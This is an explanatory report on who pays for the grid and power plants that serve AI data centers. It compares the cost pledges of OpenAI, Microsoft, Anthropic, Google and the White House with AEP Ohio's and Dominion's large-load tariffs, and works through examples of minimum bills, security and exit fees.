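Falling payments could eventually leave the campus paying less than its neighbors, even though regulators wrote its contract to make it pay more. If the $250 per kilowatt in the main example fell at the same rate as this plant's cost, the campus would be paying $150 by the 21st year. By then, the utility might have built other expensive plants that raised its average to $160. A company that could choose between the two methods each year would choose the average cost when its plant was new and the incremental cost once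 the plant was old, so a commission has to hold it to one method.

Spare capacity can run out, too. Suppose the campus takes the utility's spare gigawatt and pays the average price, so the other customers save $91 million a year. Their own demand stays flat for five years and then rises by a gigawatt. The spare plants would have covered that growth, but the campus is using them, so the utility has to build new capacity at $250 per kilowatt. The other customers then pay about $146 million a year more than they would have without the campus. A study of only the first five years would find that the campus lowered bills and would miss the later increase.

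### How other promises define the cost

OpenAI was not the first company to promise to pay its own way, and the other pledges define the cost somewhat differently.

Microsoft published its version in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* on 13 January 2026. It promised to ask for rates that include "the costs of adding and using the electricity infrastructure" for its data centers. "Adding" suggests incremental cost, and "using" suggests a share of the cost of existing infrastructure. Read literally, the promise is to pay some of both, which is more than either method alone would charge Microsoft. The company also promises to keep paying for improvements to transmission lines and substations when its expansion requires them. It rejects the argument that AI's benefits justify having the public help pay for its electricity, and calls that arrangement unfair when technology companies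 are so profitable.

Microsoft's promise has limits that resemble OpenAI's. It applies to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates. Its stated goal is to keep the cost off residential customers, which leaves out small businesses. Microsoft can also only ask to pay higher rates, which a commission has to approve, though a commission is unlikely to refuse.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made its promise on 11 February (Plautz 2026, *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*). Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* says that data centers raise bills by requiring new grid equipment and by adding demand that pushes up market prices. The company promises to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the shares that other consumers would otherwise pay. For the $300 million line above, this seems to match the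 first answer. The promise might not cover an upgrade that regional planners order three years later because demand across the area has grown.

Anthropic goes further than the others on market prices. It says it will work to bring new generation online to match its data centers' needs. Where that generation isn't running yet, it says it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects". This commitment includes higher prices for other customers in the cost of serving the data center, which neither embedded nor incremental cost normally does. Covering those price effects is also the hardest part to carry out, and Anthropic doesn't say how the money would reach the customers who paid the higher prices.

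Anthropic's promise also depends on who builds the site. It directly covers data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own work, while OpenAI's Compact applies only to campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. Where Anthropic leases space in existing data centers, it is only "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices.

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February, according to the EPA (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on 4 March. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation and cover all the upgrades to power delivery that their data centers require. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states,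 and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), which the president issued the same day, is broader. It says that AI companies must pay "the full cost of the energy and infrastructure" behind their data centers, and it records the companies' guarantee that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. Like OpenAI's January promise, the guarantee is about other people's bills, so in principle it includes market prices, but it has no method for measuring them.

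OpenAI therefore signed a wider promise in March than the one it published in November. The White House summary refers to the companies' data centers without requiring that they own and operate them, although it is debatable whether a building OpenAI rents is one of "their" data centers. Oracle's signature may matter more, because Oracle is OpenAI's partner at five of the nine sites in the earlier table, including Abilene. In July the president extended the pledge to others. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* counts 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors among the new members, and describes the pledge as non-binding.

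Google's promise to pay for all its own energy in Wyoming covers one project, its first data center in the state. Walter (2026) announced the $17 billion investment on 5 November in *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*. The utility American Electric Power will build a 702-megawatt plant for the site, with fuel cells that turn natural gas into electricity, according to Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*.

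The incremental cost of serving Google is easier to calculate with a dedicated plant, because nobody has to estimate what share of the plant serves Google. That cost is roughly the cost of the plant. *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that Google also promises to capture carbon dioxide emissions. If Google is to pay for all its energy, as it says it will, the price it pays should include the cost of the capture equipment.

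Deutscher writes that Google will also finance related grid upgrades in Wyoming. The company is more cautious about its data centers in general. Google says in *Powering our data centers* that it pays for 100% of the electricity they use but will "contribute to" shared grid infrastructure. A company that pays an average share of a new line contributes to it, even if the utility built the line because of that company.

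The table compares these promises with the five ways a campus's costs can reach other customers. The OpenAI column relies on press accounts of the Compact.

| Route to other customers' bills | OpenAI, Compact | Microsoft | Anthropic | White House pledge | Google, Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The campus's own connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network upgrades | Yes, extent unclear | Yes, where its expansion requires them | Yes, if needed to connect | Yes, if the data center requires them | "Related" upgrades |
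| New power plants | Depends on the meaning of "infrastructure" | Yes, through the rates it asks for | Will work to add matching supply | Yes, "build, bring, or buy" | Yes, a dedicated plant |
| Higher market prices | No promise reported | General promise not to raise prices, no method | Yes, by estimate, until new supply is running | General guarantee for households, no method | No promise reported |
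| Equipment left unpaid for when a project fails | Yes, financial assurances | No specific promise | No specific promise | Partly, "whether they use the electricity or not" | No promise reported |

OpenAI's Compact covers failed projects better than Anthropic's plan or the White House pledge does. Anthropic plans to pay for grid upgrades through higher monthly electricity charges, which works while a data center is running. If the data center closes early, the charges stop unless its contract says otherwise, and part of the upgrade remains unpaid for. The White House pledge covers companies that use less power than they reserved. But the White House describes the payments as being for power and infrastructure "brought online" to serve the data centers, so the pledge may not cover a half-built substation for a canceled campus.

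## How does a utility tariff make a data center pay its costs?

OpenAI's pledge leads to payments only when somebody signs a contract with a utility, and a tariff often sets the contract's terms. A tariff is the schedule of prices and conditions under which a utility serves a class of customers, and the state utility commission usually has to approve it. A large-load tariff applies to very large customers and requires long contracts, minimum payments and security against nonpayment. It binds whoever signs the contract, so it can cover the partner-owned sites that OpenAI's Compact leaves out.

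A utility can also agree to such terms privately with a single customer. *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*, a guide from the Smart Electric Power Alliance, argues that publishing them in a tariff makes them more transparent and consistent.

Tariffs in Ohio and Virginia show how this works in different kinds of markets. AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), only delivers power. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved the utility's data center tariff in July 2025. Dominion Energy Virginia also owns power plants. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a new rate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest customers in November 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

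### From a request to a monthly bill

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page sets out the process for new data centers of 25 megawatts or more, and for expansions of that size:

1. The developer asks for service at a specific site and gives the final size and a timetable. It must own or lease the land, or hold an option to buy it.
2. The developer pays for an engineering study, which costs between $10,000 and $100,000 depending on size. If it doesn't pay within 45 days, it loses its place in the queue. AEP Ohio then works out what equipment the site needs.
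3. The developer signs a letter of agreement about construction. If it cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, it must reimburse all of AEP Ohio's buildout costs.
4. The developer signs a service contract, which fixes how much power it reserves and for how long. It has 60 days to sign both documents, and must post security unless its finances are very strong.
5. Service begins, and the customer may take up to four years to reach full size. The reserved amount in its contract must be at least 50% of the final figure in the first year, then 65%, 80% and 90%.
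6. The customer pays monthly bills, with a minimum, until the contract ends.

The letter of agreement expires once the project is complete, and from then on the utility relies on the minimum bills to recover its remaining costs. These may include part of the campus's own connection, if the developer didn't pay for all of it up front. The Ohio commission's order, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case, records that the data center companies wanted to limit a developer's liability under the letter to its upfront contribution to construction. AEP Ohio answered that its local investments cost significantly more than that contribution covers.

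Regional transmission lines go through PJM's planning process, and transmission rates spread their cost among customers. The data center pays those rates like other customers, so the tariff doesn't charge it the full incremental cost of a new regional line. The tariff mainly sets how much power the data center has to pay for.

### The bill for power a campus doesn't use

A large customer's bill usually has two main parts. The energy charge depends on how many kilowatt-hours the customer uses during the month. The demand charge depends on the customer's peak draw in kilowatts and covers equipment that must be sized for that peak. Without a minimum charge, a customer could reserve a gigawatt, use very little of it, and leave others to pay for the lines.

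AEP Ohio bills a data center for at least 85% of its highest monthly demand over the previous 11 months or a set share of the power it reserved, whichever is greater. That share rises with the data center's size and reaches 85% for large sites.

For example, a campus that reserves 1 gigawatt but draws only 500 megawatts pays for 850 megawatts. If the charges for wires were $10 a month per kilowatt, a round number for illustration, the campus would owe $8.5 million a month, or $102 million a year. It would owe $60 million a year if it paid only for what it used, and $78 million a year under the earlier tariff, which had a 65% minimum according to the law firm Vorys.

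The campus effectively pays $17 for each kilowatt it uses instead of $10. It still doesn't pay for 150 megawatts that AEP Ohio has to keep available for it, which would cost it $18 million a year. A campus that steadily uses at least 85% of the capacity it reserved pays nothing extra.

The penalty is smaller as a share of the whole bill. If the campus runs steadily at 500 megawatts, it uses about 365 million kilowatt-hours a month. At 5 cents each, that adds $18.25 million, and AEP Ohio's minimum doesn't apply to this energy charge. The minimum raises the total monthly bill from $23.25 million to $26.75 million, or by about 15%. A company that needs power quickly might well accept that increase.

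The energy consulting firm E3 (2026) describes these payments as shifting forecasting risk from the utility to the customer. That seems right, since the developer knows far more about its own plans. But the parties in Ohio disagreed over how much risk to shift. AEP Ohio first asked for a 90% minimum. Amazon's data center company replied that developers plan for the worst case and normally peak below it, and that cooling needs change with the seasons. The commission's staff worried that a low minimum would encourage developers to reserve more capacity than they need.

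A witness for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, argued that a 60% minimum would be enough. He calculated that 6,407 megawatts of new data centers paying that minimum for eight years would bring in about $2.1 billion in today's money, while a new extra-high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years on the same basis. AEP Ohio objected that he had counted one line when it might need three. Three lines would cost $3.6 billion, and an 85% minimum on the same data centers would bring in only about $3 billion. The comparison is rough, because transmission rates would rise as the lines were built, and the minimum payments would rise with them. Still, it suggests that whether the minimum payments cover the new lines depends more on how much AEP has to build than on the choice between 60% and 85%.

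The settlement also bars new data centers under the tariff from AEP Ohio programs that base a customer's transmission charge on its use during one or six peak periods. Customers in these programs can pay much less by cutting their use during those periods.

### Why should data centers have their own class?

AEP Ohio's tariff applies only to data centers, and data center companies called this unfair. In October 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, including a manufacturers' group, filed a proposed settlement. It would have covered any new customer above 50 megawatts, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that the transmission system was short of capacity. AEP Ohio filed a competing settlement 13 days later with the commission's staff, the state consumer advocate, Walmart and two other groups.

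AEP Ohio argued that data centers were causing the problem. They accounted for only 600 of central Ohio's 4,000 megawatts of peak demand, but the utility had signed agreements that would add 4,400 megawatts by 2030, all but 400 of them for data centers. Data centers had asked for another 30,000 megawatts, more than seven times the region's existing peak.

The commission adopted AEP Ohio's settlement. It found that data centers bring "a different type of risk, as well as an increased amount of risk", as quoted by EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute. According to the order that Walmart filed, the data center companies argued that AEP Ohio's settlement discriminated against one industry and that their own did not.

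The complaint has some merit. A new factory that reserves 300 megawatts and then closes would leave the same unused line as a data center. According to the utility's figures, data centers account for most of the growth, which is a good reason to write the rule now but not an obvious reason to exempt the factory. The other side's best argument is that data centers share risks, so many could cut back in the same year if demand for AI computing fell.

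Virginia mostly avoided the problem by basing its rate class, GS-5, on how customers use power. The class covers any customer that reserves or draws at least 25 megawatts at one site and has a load factor (average use as a share of peak use) of at least 75%. AEP Ohio says data centers often exceed 95%. In practice the class is mainly data centers, but a smelter running day and night could also qualify.

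### The price still comes from a rate case

A minimum payment sets the least capacity a data center must pay for, but the commission decides the price separately. If a utility charges $8 per kilowatt for capacity that costs it $10, an 85% minimum guarantees only 85% of the $8. Other customers may have to cover the rest of the cost.

A separate class at least makes this visible. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) reports a study of how much each class contributed to Dominion's return, which is roughly what remains after a class has covered its share of running costs, as a percentage of the investment that serves it. The customers who will move into GS-5 contributed 6.28% in 2024, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting, while the customers staying in their old class contributed 20.75%. For transmission alone, the GS-5 group's figure was 3.01%.

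On these figures, the largest users were getting a much better deal than other large customers. But the result depends on how costs are divided, and the study used the same method for every function, while Dominion's actual transmission rates use a different one. The commission has ordered Dominion to prepare three alternative ways of dividing the cost of its power plants for the next rate review in 2027. It also ordered alternatives for transmission. A change of method could shift large sums between homes and data centers even if the terms of GS-5 stayed the same.

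Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the commission for raising rates while putting off a decision on data center costs. The advocacy group's criticism is reasonable, because households started paying higher rates in January 2026, well before that review. But the commission did cut one cost in the meantime. Dominion wanted rates to reflect all of its forecast spending on data centers, and the commission counted only projects with signed service agreements or with construction letters that were signed or pending. Dominion can ask for more later if it spends more.

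### Who pays for the power plants?

AEP Ohio's minimum covers wires but not generation, which data centers buy from competing suppliers. A data center that doesn't choose a supplier gets the same default service as many households, and the companies that supply that service have to price in the risk of a huge customer arriving or leaving.

AEP Ohio proposed separate auctions for data centers, then dropped the idea from its settlement. Constellation, a power supplier, warned the commission that everyone on default service would keep paying for the risk. AEP Ohio argued that the rival proposal would mainly raise prices and suppliers' profits.

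In August 2026 the commission addressed this part of the problem with new terms that keep the cost of serving data centers from falling on other customers on the default rate, according to a commission press release in the Athens County Independent. Data centers must also notify AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). Neither measure stops a large new buyer from raising the wholesale price for everyone.

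Virginia's tariff does set a minimum charge for power plants, but it covers only 60% of the power a customer reserves, compared with 85% for wires. The campus from the earlier example would pay for 600 megawatts of generation while using 500. If Dominion had built plants for the whole gigawatt, the minimum would not cover the other 400 megawatts. Dominion might find other buyers for that power, especially while demand is growing, but households bear some of the risk that it won't. The minimum also excludes the cost of capacity that Dominion buys through PJM.

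New GS-5 customers owe the generation minimum even if they buy their electricity from another supplier. The commission reasoned that Dominion has to plan and build for customers who can switch suppliers, because they might return.

Some large customers can also choose rates that follow the wholesale market instead of Dominion's own costs. They would do so when the market is cheaper, which could leave the remaining customers covering more of the cost of Dominion's plants. The commission kept these options but told Dominion to limit them to its shortfall in energy and capacity.

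A utility can also assign a new plant directly to the customers who need it, so that its cost is never shared among all customers. *Large Load Tariffs and Projects*, from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of shareholder-owned utilities, describes a 2,000-megawatt gas plant proposed by Arizona Public Service. The utility would offer part of the plant to large customers by subscription. This protects other customers as long as the subscriptions cover their part of the plant's full cost and last long enough. The cost of the rest of the plant can still end up in everyone's rates.

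### Contract length, security and resale

The main terms of the two tariffs are as follows.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 23 July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who it covers | New data centers of 25 megawatts or more | Customers of 25 megawatts or more with a load factor of at least 75% |
| Contract | Ramp-up of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | 14 years, including a ramp-up of up to 4 |
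| Minimum for wires | Up to 85% of reserved power | 85% of reserved power |
| Minimum for power plants | None | 60% of reserved power |
| Security | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, with an exemption for very strong finances | $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70% for good credit |
| Leaving early | Possible from 5 years after the ramp-up, for 36 months of minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges |
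| Giving up reserved power | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it | Up to 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it |

A long contract protects other customers from paying for equipment that a data center abandons, but neither contract lasts as long as the equipment. Walmart pointed out in the Ohio case that utilities typically recover transmission costs over several decades.

Leaving an AEP Ohio contract early saves a customer little. The customer can't leave until five years after the ramp-up, and it then owes three more years of minimum charges, for a total of eight years, the same as if it had stayed to the end of the contract. Under the settlement, AEP Ohio must propose a way to return exit fees to its other customers within six months of receiving them. Virginia's commission hasn't yet decided what will happen to exit fees there.

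Dominion's 85% minimum for wires applies to a customer's current reservation, which the customer can reduce. With three years' notice, a customer that reserved 1,000 megawatts can cut its reservation to 800 megawatts for free. Its minimum is then 85% of 800, or 680 megawatts, so it could pay for as little as 68% of its original reservation.

A one-gigawatt customer of Dominion would have to post $1.5 billion in security, or $450 million with the largest credit discount, and Dominion would release a fourteenth of it each year. In Ohio, a customer can avoid posting security if it has high credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the security. The commission's one change to AEP Ohio's settlement was to let a financial sponsor provide the security if it also signs the contract, according to Utility Dive. If a developer partnered with OpenAI is the utility's customer, OpenAI could co-sign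 the contract and take on a direct obligation to the utility that its public pledge doesn't create.

The limits on resale are meant to prevent speculation. Without them, a developer could reserve a gigawatt with no firm plan to use it, then sell its place once power became scarce. Meanwhile, the utility might build for demand that doesn't exist. AEP Ohio lets a data center transfer up to a quarter of its reservation, but both companies must state in writing that neither paid the other anything beyond the cost of the transfer. The new customer must also post its own security. The rival settlement would have allowed transfers of up to half, which AEP Ohio argued would create an unlawful secondary market in capacity.

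Both tariffs are much weaker for customers who signed early. Dominion's 14-year term and security requirement apply only to contracts signed from January 2027, which gave developers 13 months after the commission's order to sign on the old terms. AEP Ohio signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts of data centers before its tariff took effect and 5,642 megawatts under it by February 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026). So about two-thirds of the total was exempt from the new rules. AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change this.

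### What happened to the queue in Ohio?

The tariff seems to have cut requests by more than four-fifths. AEP Ohio had more than 30,000 megawatts in its queue before the tariff. That fell to 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites once developers had to pay for a study, and to the 5,642 megawatts above once they also had to sign contracts and provide security.

AEP Ohio concluded that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). This is plausible, because a request had previously cost developers very little, and a fee of at most $100,000 is trivial for a company that really intends to build a gigawatt campus. So the fall from 30,000 to 13,000 megawatts probably included many projects that would never have been built.

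The second fall is harder to interpret. Some developers may have had serious plans but found the terms too expensive or the wait too long. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the 85% minimum, the 12-year contracts and the exit penalties could drive data centers to other states. That might not be bad for Ohio households worried about their bills, though the state would lose investment and tax revenue. But a data center that goes to another state in the PJM market can still push up prices in Ohio.

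Large developers evidently still want to build in Ohio. AEP's contracted large loads across all its utilities rose by 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). This is probably the Pike County campus where OpenAI plans to be the main user. Its load is nearly twice the total that AEP Ohio had signed under the tariff by February.

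Ohio manufacturers argued in February 2026 that AEP Ohio's forecast of data center demand was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. In slides for PJM, AEP (2025) had multiplied the 13 gigawatts of study requests by the tariff's 85% and put the resulting 11.1 gigawatts into its forecast. But those developers had only paid for a study. Even a customer that signs a contract commits only to pay for 85% of the capacity it reserves, and may use less. If PJM secures power for demand that never appears, customers across the region can end up paying for it. AEP Ohio later told the commission that transmission planners would use the much lower figure from signed contracts.

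### How many states have such tariffs?

Large-load tariffs have spread quickly. SEPA counted 104 tariffs and service rules in 37 states on 30 June 2026, including proposals that commissions hadn't yet approved. Three months earlier, the count was 77 in 36 states, with 51 of the 77 approved, according to *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026). Commissions approved 29 tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. OpenAI's projects in Georgia and Wisconsin fall under those states' separate rules for very large customers.

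The count is a poor measure of how well households are protected, because it includes any state where at least one utility has a tariff or has proposed one. The terms also vary widely. About half of the tariffs have a minimum size of 50 megawatts or more, so they would not cover a 40-megawatt data center, though AEP Ohio's would. Pennsylvania's proposed model tariff has an 80% minimum, close to Ohio's, but allows contracts as short as five years. Most of these tariffs are so new that no large customer has reached the end of its contract, and experts told Utility Dive that it is too soon to know whether they work as intended.

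## Who pays if a campus is delayed, reduced or cancelled?

If a campus is delayed, reduced or cancelled, the developer owes the utility only what its contract requires. The utility's other customers or its shareholders bear any cost beyond that, plus any part of the debt the developer can't pay. Financial security from the developer protects them only against the unpaid debt. If a departing customer owes $500 million under its contract, the utility can't collect more than that, even if it holds $2 billion in security.

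### Cash, letters of credit and guarantees

A cash deposit protects other customers best, because the utility already has the money. But it also costs the developer the most, because the developer could otherwise spend that money on computers.

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the utility on demand, usually once the utility presents a signed statement that the customer has defaulted. The bank has to pay even if the customer is bankrupt. These letters often run for a year at a time, so a careful utility insists on the right to draw the whole amount if the bank declines to renew. The bank charges a fee for taking this risk. At an illustrative rate of 1.5%, a $2 billion letter would cost $30 million a year. A bank that doubted the customer would charge more or ask for cash collateral.

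A guarantee is a promise by another company, often the customer's parent, to pay the customer's debts. Developers commonly put each data center in a separate company that owns little else, so a utility without a guarantee may have a claim on little more than a half-finished building. Guarantees cost little to provide, but they can fail when the utility needs them. A collapse in demand for AI could make a parent company abandon a campus and also leave it unable to honor its guarantee. A letter of credit from a sound bank mostly avoids this problem because the bank makes the payment.

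Utilities calculate the amount of security in different ways. Dominion's new tariff sets it per megawatt, and AEP Ohio's sets it as a share of the minimum bills. A utility could also tie it to what it has spent or committed for the campus. If it had spent $300 million and would owe suppliers another $200 million for canceling its orders, it would need $500 million in security at that point. This method follows the possible loss most closely, but the amount has to rise before each new order. Once the campus is running, the utility usually releases the security in stages.

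### A $2 billion example

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on equipment for one campus. It recovers the money evenly over 30 years, or about $67 million a year, and earns a 10% return on the amount not yet recovered. The campus pays exactly these costs under a 12-year contract.

When the contract ends, the customer has paid off $800 million of the equipment's cost, and $1.2 billion is left. The customer can then leave without owing anything, because the exit fee applies only to customers that leave early. If nobody else needs the equipment and the commission keeps its cost in rates, other customers pay the $1.2 billion over the next 18 years, plus a $1.14 billion return on the utility's investment.

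If the customer instead cancels just before opening, it has paid nothing, and only its security covers any of the $2 billion. Suppose the security equals half of all minimum charges over the contract, as in Ohio, with an 85% minimum. The campus would have paid $2.76 billion over 12 years, including the return. The minimum charges would be 85% of that, or about $2.35 billion, and the security would be half of those charges, or about $1.17 billion, leaving about $830 million uncovered.

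The table assumes that the customer owes the full unpaid cost under the contract whenever it leaves, that it can't pay, and that the utility releases the security evenly over the 12 years.

| When the customer leaves | Unpaid cost | Security held | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before opening | $2,000 million | $1,173 million | $827 million |
| After 5 years | $1,667 million | $684 million | $983 million |
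| After 12 years | $1,200 million | None | $1,200 million |

The uncovered amount grows because the utility releases the security over 12 years but recovers its investment over 30.

To close every gap, the contract would need an exit fee equal to the unpaid cost, and the utility would need to hold security for the same amount. Both would start at $2 billion and fall to $1.2 billion by the end of the contract, when the fee would still apply. Alternatively, the utility could recover the whole $2 billion within the 12 years. This would raise the campus's first-year bill from $267 million to $367 million and leave nothing to collect at the end, but the utility would still need security for the unpaid part until then.

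If the campus opens a year late and pays nothing in the meantime, somebody has to cover a year's return on the $2 billion investment, which is $200 million. The contract can prevent this by starting the minimum charges on a fixed date, whether or not the campus is open. If the campus opens at half its planned size and nobody else can use the spare equipment, about $1 billion of the investment would go unused. Minimum charges based on the planned size would cover most of that cost, but only until the contract ends.

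A developer could fairly object that full security assumes the equipment becomes worthless. If another data center took over the lines and plants after two years, the loss would be much smaller than $2 billion. That is quite likely if one company fails while demand for AI keeps growing, but much less likely if many AI companies cut back at once. *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?* (Woods, 2026) describes how such a broad cutback could happen. Chip makers, developers and lenders each have sensible reasons to take part in the expansion, but all of them rely on AI customers eventually paying enough to support it. If those customers didn't, the utility would be looking for new customers just when several others were leaving.

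### What the Compact leaves open

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's promised assurances apply if a project is "delayed, reduced or canceled". That wording covers the $2 billion risk before a campus opens, but not the $1.2 billion left if the campus opens on time, runs for 12 years and then closes. OpenAI's broader promise to pay the full cost of infrastructure arguably covers the $1.2 billion, but a contract would have to oblige OpenAI to pay it.

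The press accounts don't give the amount or form of the financial security. Its stated purpose is to protect other customers, which could mean covering the utility's entire loss or only part of it. The form matters because a $2 billion letter of credit would be worth considerably more to a utility than OpenAI's own guarantee for the same amount.

It is also unclear who would hold the assurance. The utility could hold it, which may be enough in Georgia, where one company owns most of the system. In Ohio, one company may build the local lines, another the regional lines and a third the power plant. Assurance held by the local utility doesn't necessarily protect customers from the other two companies' costs.

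The phrase "major spending" does not specify an amount or make clear whose spending it covers. Suppose a utility orders $300 million of transformers in March and OpenAI starts construction in September. If OpenAI means its own spending, the order would be unsecured for six months. If it means the utility's spending, someone still has to decide whether $20 million of engineering work counts as major.

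OpenAI could settle all of this in its contract with each utility and publish the terms in the local compact. If a state commission adopted the rule OpenAI proposes for large customers, it would have to settle the same points for all of them.

### Can OpenAI stand behind these sums?

OpenAI's sales are growing quickly, but it still spends more than twice what it takes in. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier to about $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report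 that cites The Wall Street Journal. The same report notes that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, and that the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses $2 billion about every 17 days. It could probably provide security for one campus, since it already spends far more on computing. But the money would come from investors, and whether OpenAI can pay in five years depends on whether it keeps raising money or becomes profitable. Each additional campus would also require more security. At Dominion's rate of $1.5 million per megawatt, a 3.2-gigawatt campus like the one planned in Georgia would need $4.8 billion in security before any credit discount.

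OpenAI has also made large financial commitments to others, which Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in a critical letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They included $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft. She estimated that OpenAI's projected revenue would fall up to $300 billion short. Her estimate understates the shortfall by treating all revenue as available for these commitments, when OpenAI also has to pay its staff. But it also leaves out revenue before 2028 and assumes no growth after 2030, which makes the shortfall look larger.

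Since January, OpenAI has done better than the forecast Warren cited of $30 billion in revenue for 2026. It took in nearly $17 billion in the second and third quarters, and in October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion. However, according to Landymore, that was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. A utility deciding how much security to ask for should probably give little weight to either forecast.

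Partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave took on much of the almost $100 billion borrowed to build data centers for OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that Warren cites. If one of these partners is the utility's customer, its guarantee may be less independent of OpenAI than it looks, because a partner that relies on OpenAI's payments could run short of money at the same time as OpenAI.

Some financing has needed support from a stronger company. In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia finalized a guarantee for the first 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI's 8-gigawatt project in Ohio, as Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the federal government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, which she said would "really drop the cost of the financing". She soon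 withdrew the idea, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). Altman wrote that "taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions". If a data center needs a stronger company's guarantee to get good financing terms, a utility has reason to ask for a guarantee too before it builds the lines.

OpenAI could also find it harder to raise money. The $20 billion difference between its revenue figures added to speculation about an AI bubble, according to Landymore. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and the sale will raise less if investors become less willing to buy shares in AI companies.

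### Projects that exist only in forecasts

Utilities also plan for data centers that never get built. A developer that wants one campus may ask several utilities for power and choose whichever can connect it first. If it asks five utilities for a gigawatt each, and each counts the request in full, their combined forecasts include five gigawatts of demand for a one-gigawatt campus. Counting each request at 20% would give the right total, but a utility often doesn't know about the other four because developers keep their plans confidential.

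Utilities have some incentive to believe the demand is real. A utility that builds too little may have to turn customers away or run short of power, and it earns a return on what it builds. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that people involved in weeding out speculative projects see the utility profit model as an obstacle, along with public opposition and changing state policies. Opposition and policy changes can also stop a project that was serious when the developer applied.

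AEP Ohio's shrinking queue gives some idea of how many requests disappear. By February 2026, signed contracts covered less than a fifth of the requested power. The share that developers build could be lower, because a signed project can still fail, but some of the projects without contracts may go ahead in another state. These figures come from a single utility.

Financial commitments help utilities tell serious projects from speculative ones. A developer that requests power at five sites but builds at one could pay AEP Ohio's maximum study fee of $100,000 at each site and lose $400,000 on the four it abandoned. If each utility required a nonrefundable deposit of $50 million, the developer would lose $200 million, so it would probably apply to fewer utilities. A deposit that discourages speculation can still be far too small to protect other customers if a $2 billion project fails.

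A developer's assurance does not protect customers if the utility builds too much for the combined demand it expects. Suppose ten developers each ask a utility for a gigawatt, and it expects half of them to open campuses. It builds five gigawatts of power plants, but only three campuses open. At the earlier example's $250 a year per kilowatt, the two spare gigawatts cost $500 million a year. If the other seven developers never signed contracts, the utility has no security from them to draw on. Even if OpenAI owned one of the three campuses and paid for its gigawatt in full, households could still have to pay part of that $500 million.

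A commission can reduce this risk by refusing to count projects without signed agreements, as Virginia's did for most of Dominion's forecast spending on data centers. But a power plant can take longer to build than a data center, so if the demand turns out to be real, power may be scarce and expensive until the plant is ready.

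## How are costs divided in OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power?

Georgia Power and OpenAI have kept their contract secret, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI will pay, but state filings describe the method for dividing costs. OpenAI must pay at least a minimum bill, which Georgia Power sets to recover the forecast cost of the power plants and transmission it adds for the campus. Georgia Power has promised not to ask households to cover the shortfall if OpenAI leaves early. A rate case that begins in July 2028 will largely determine what households pay for the new plants.

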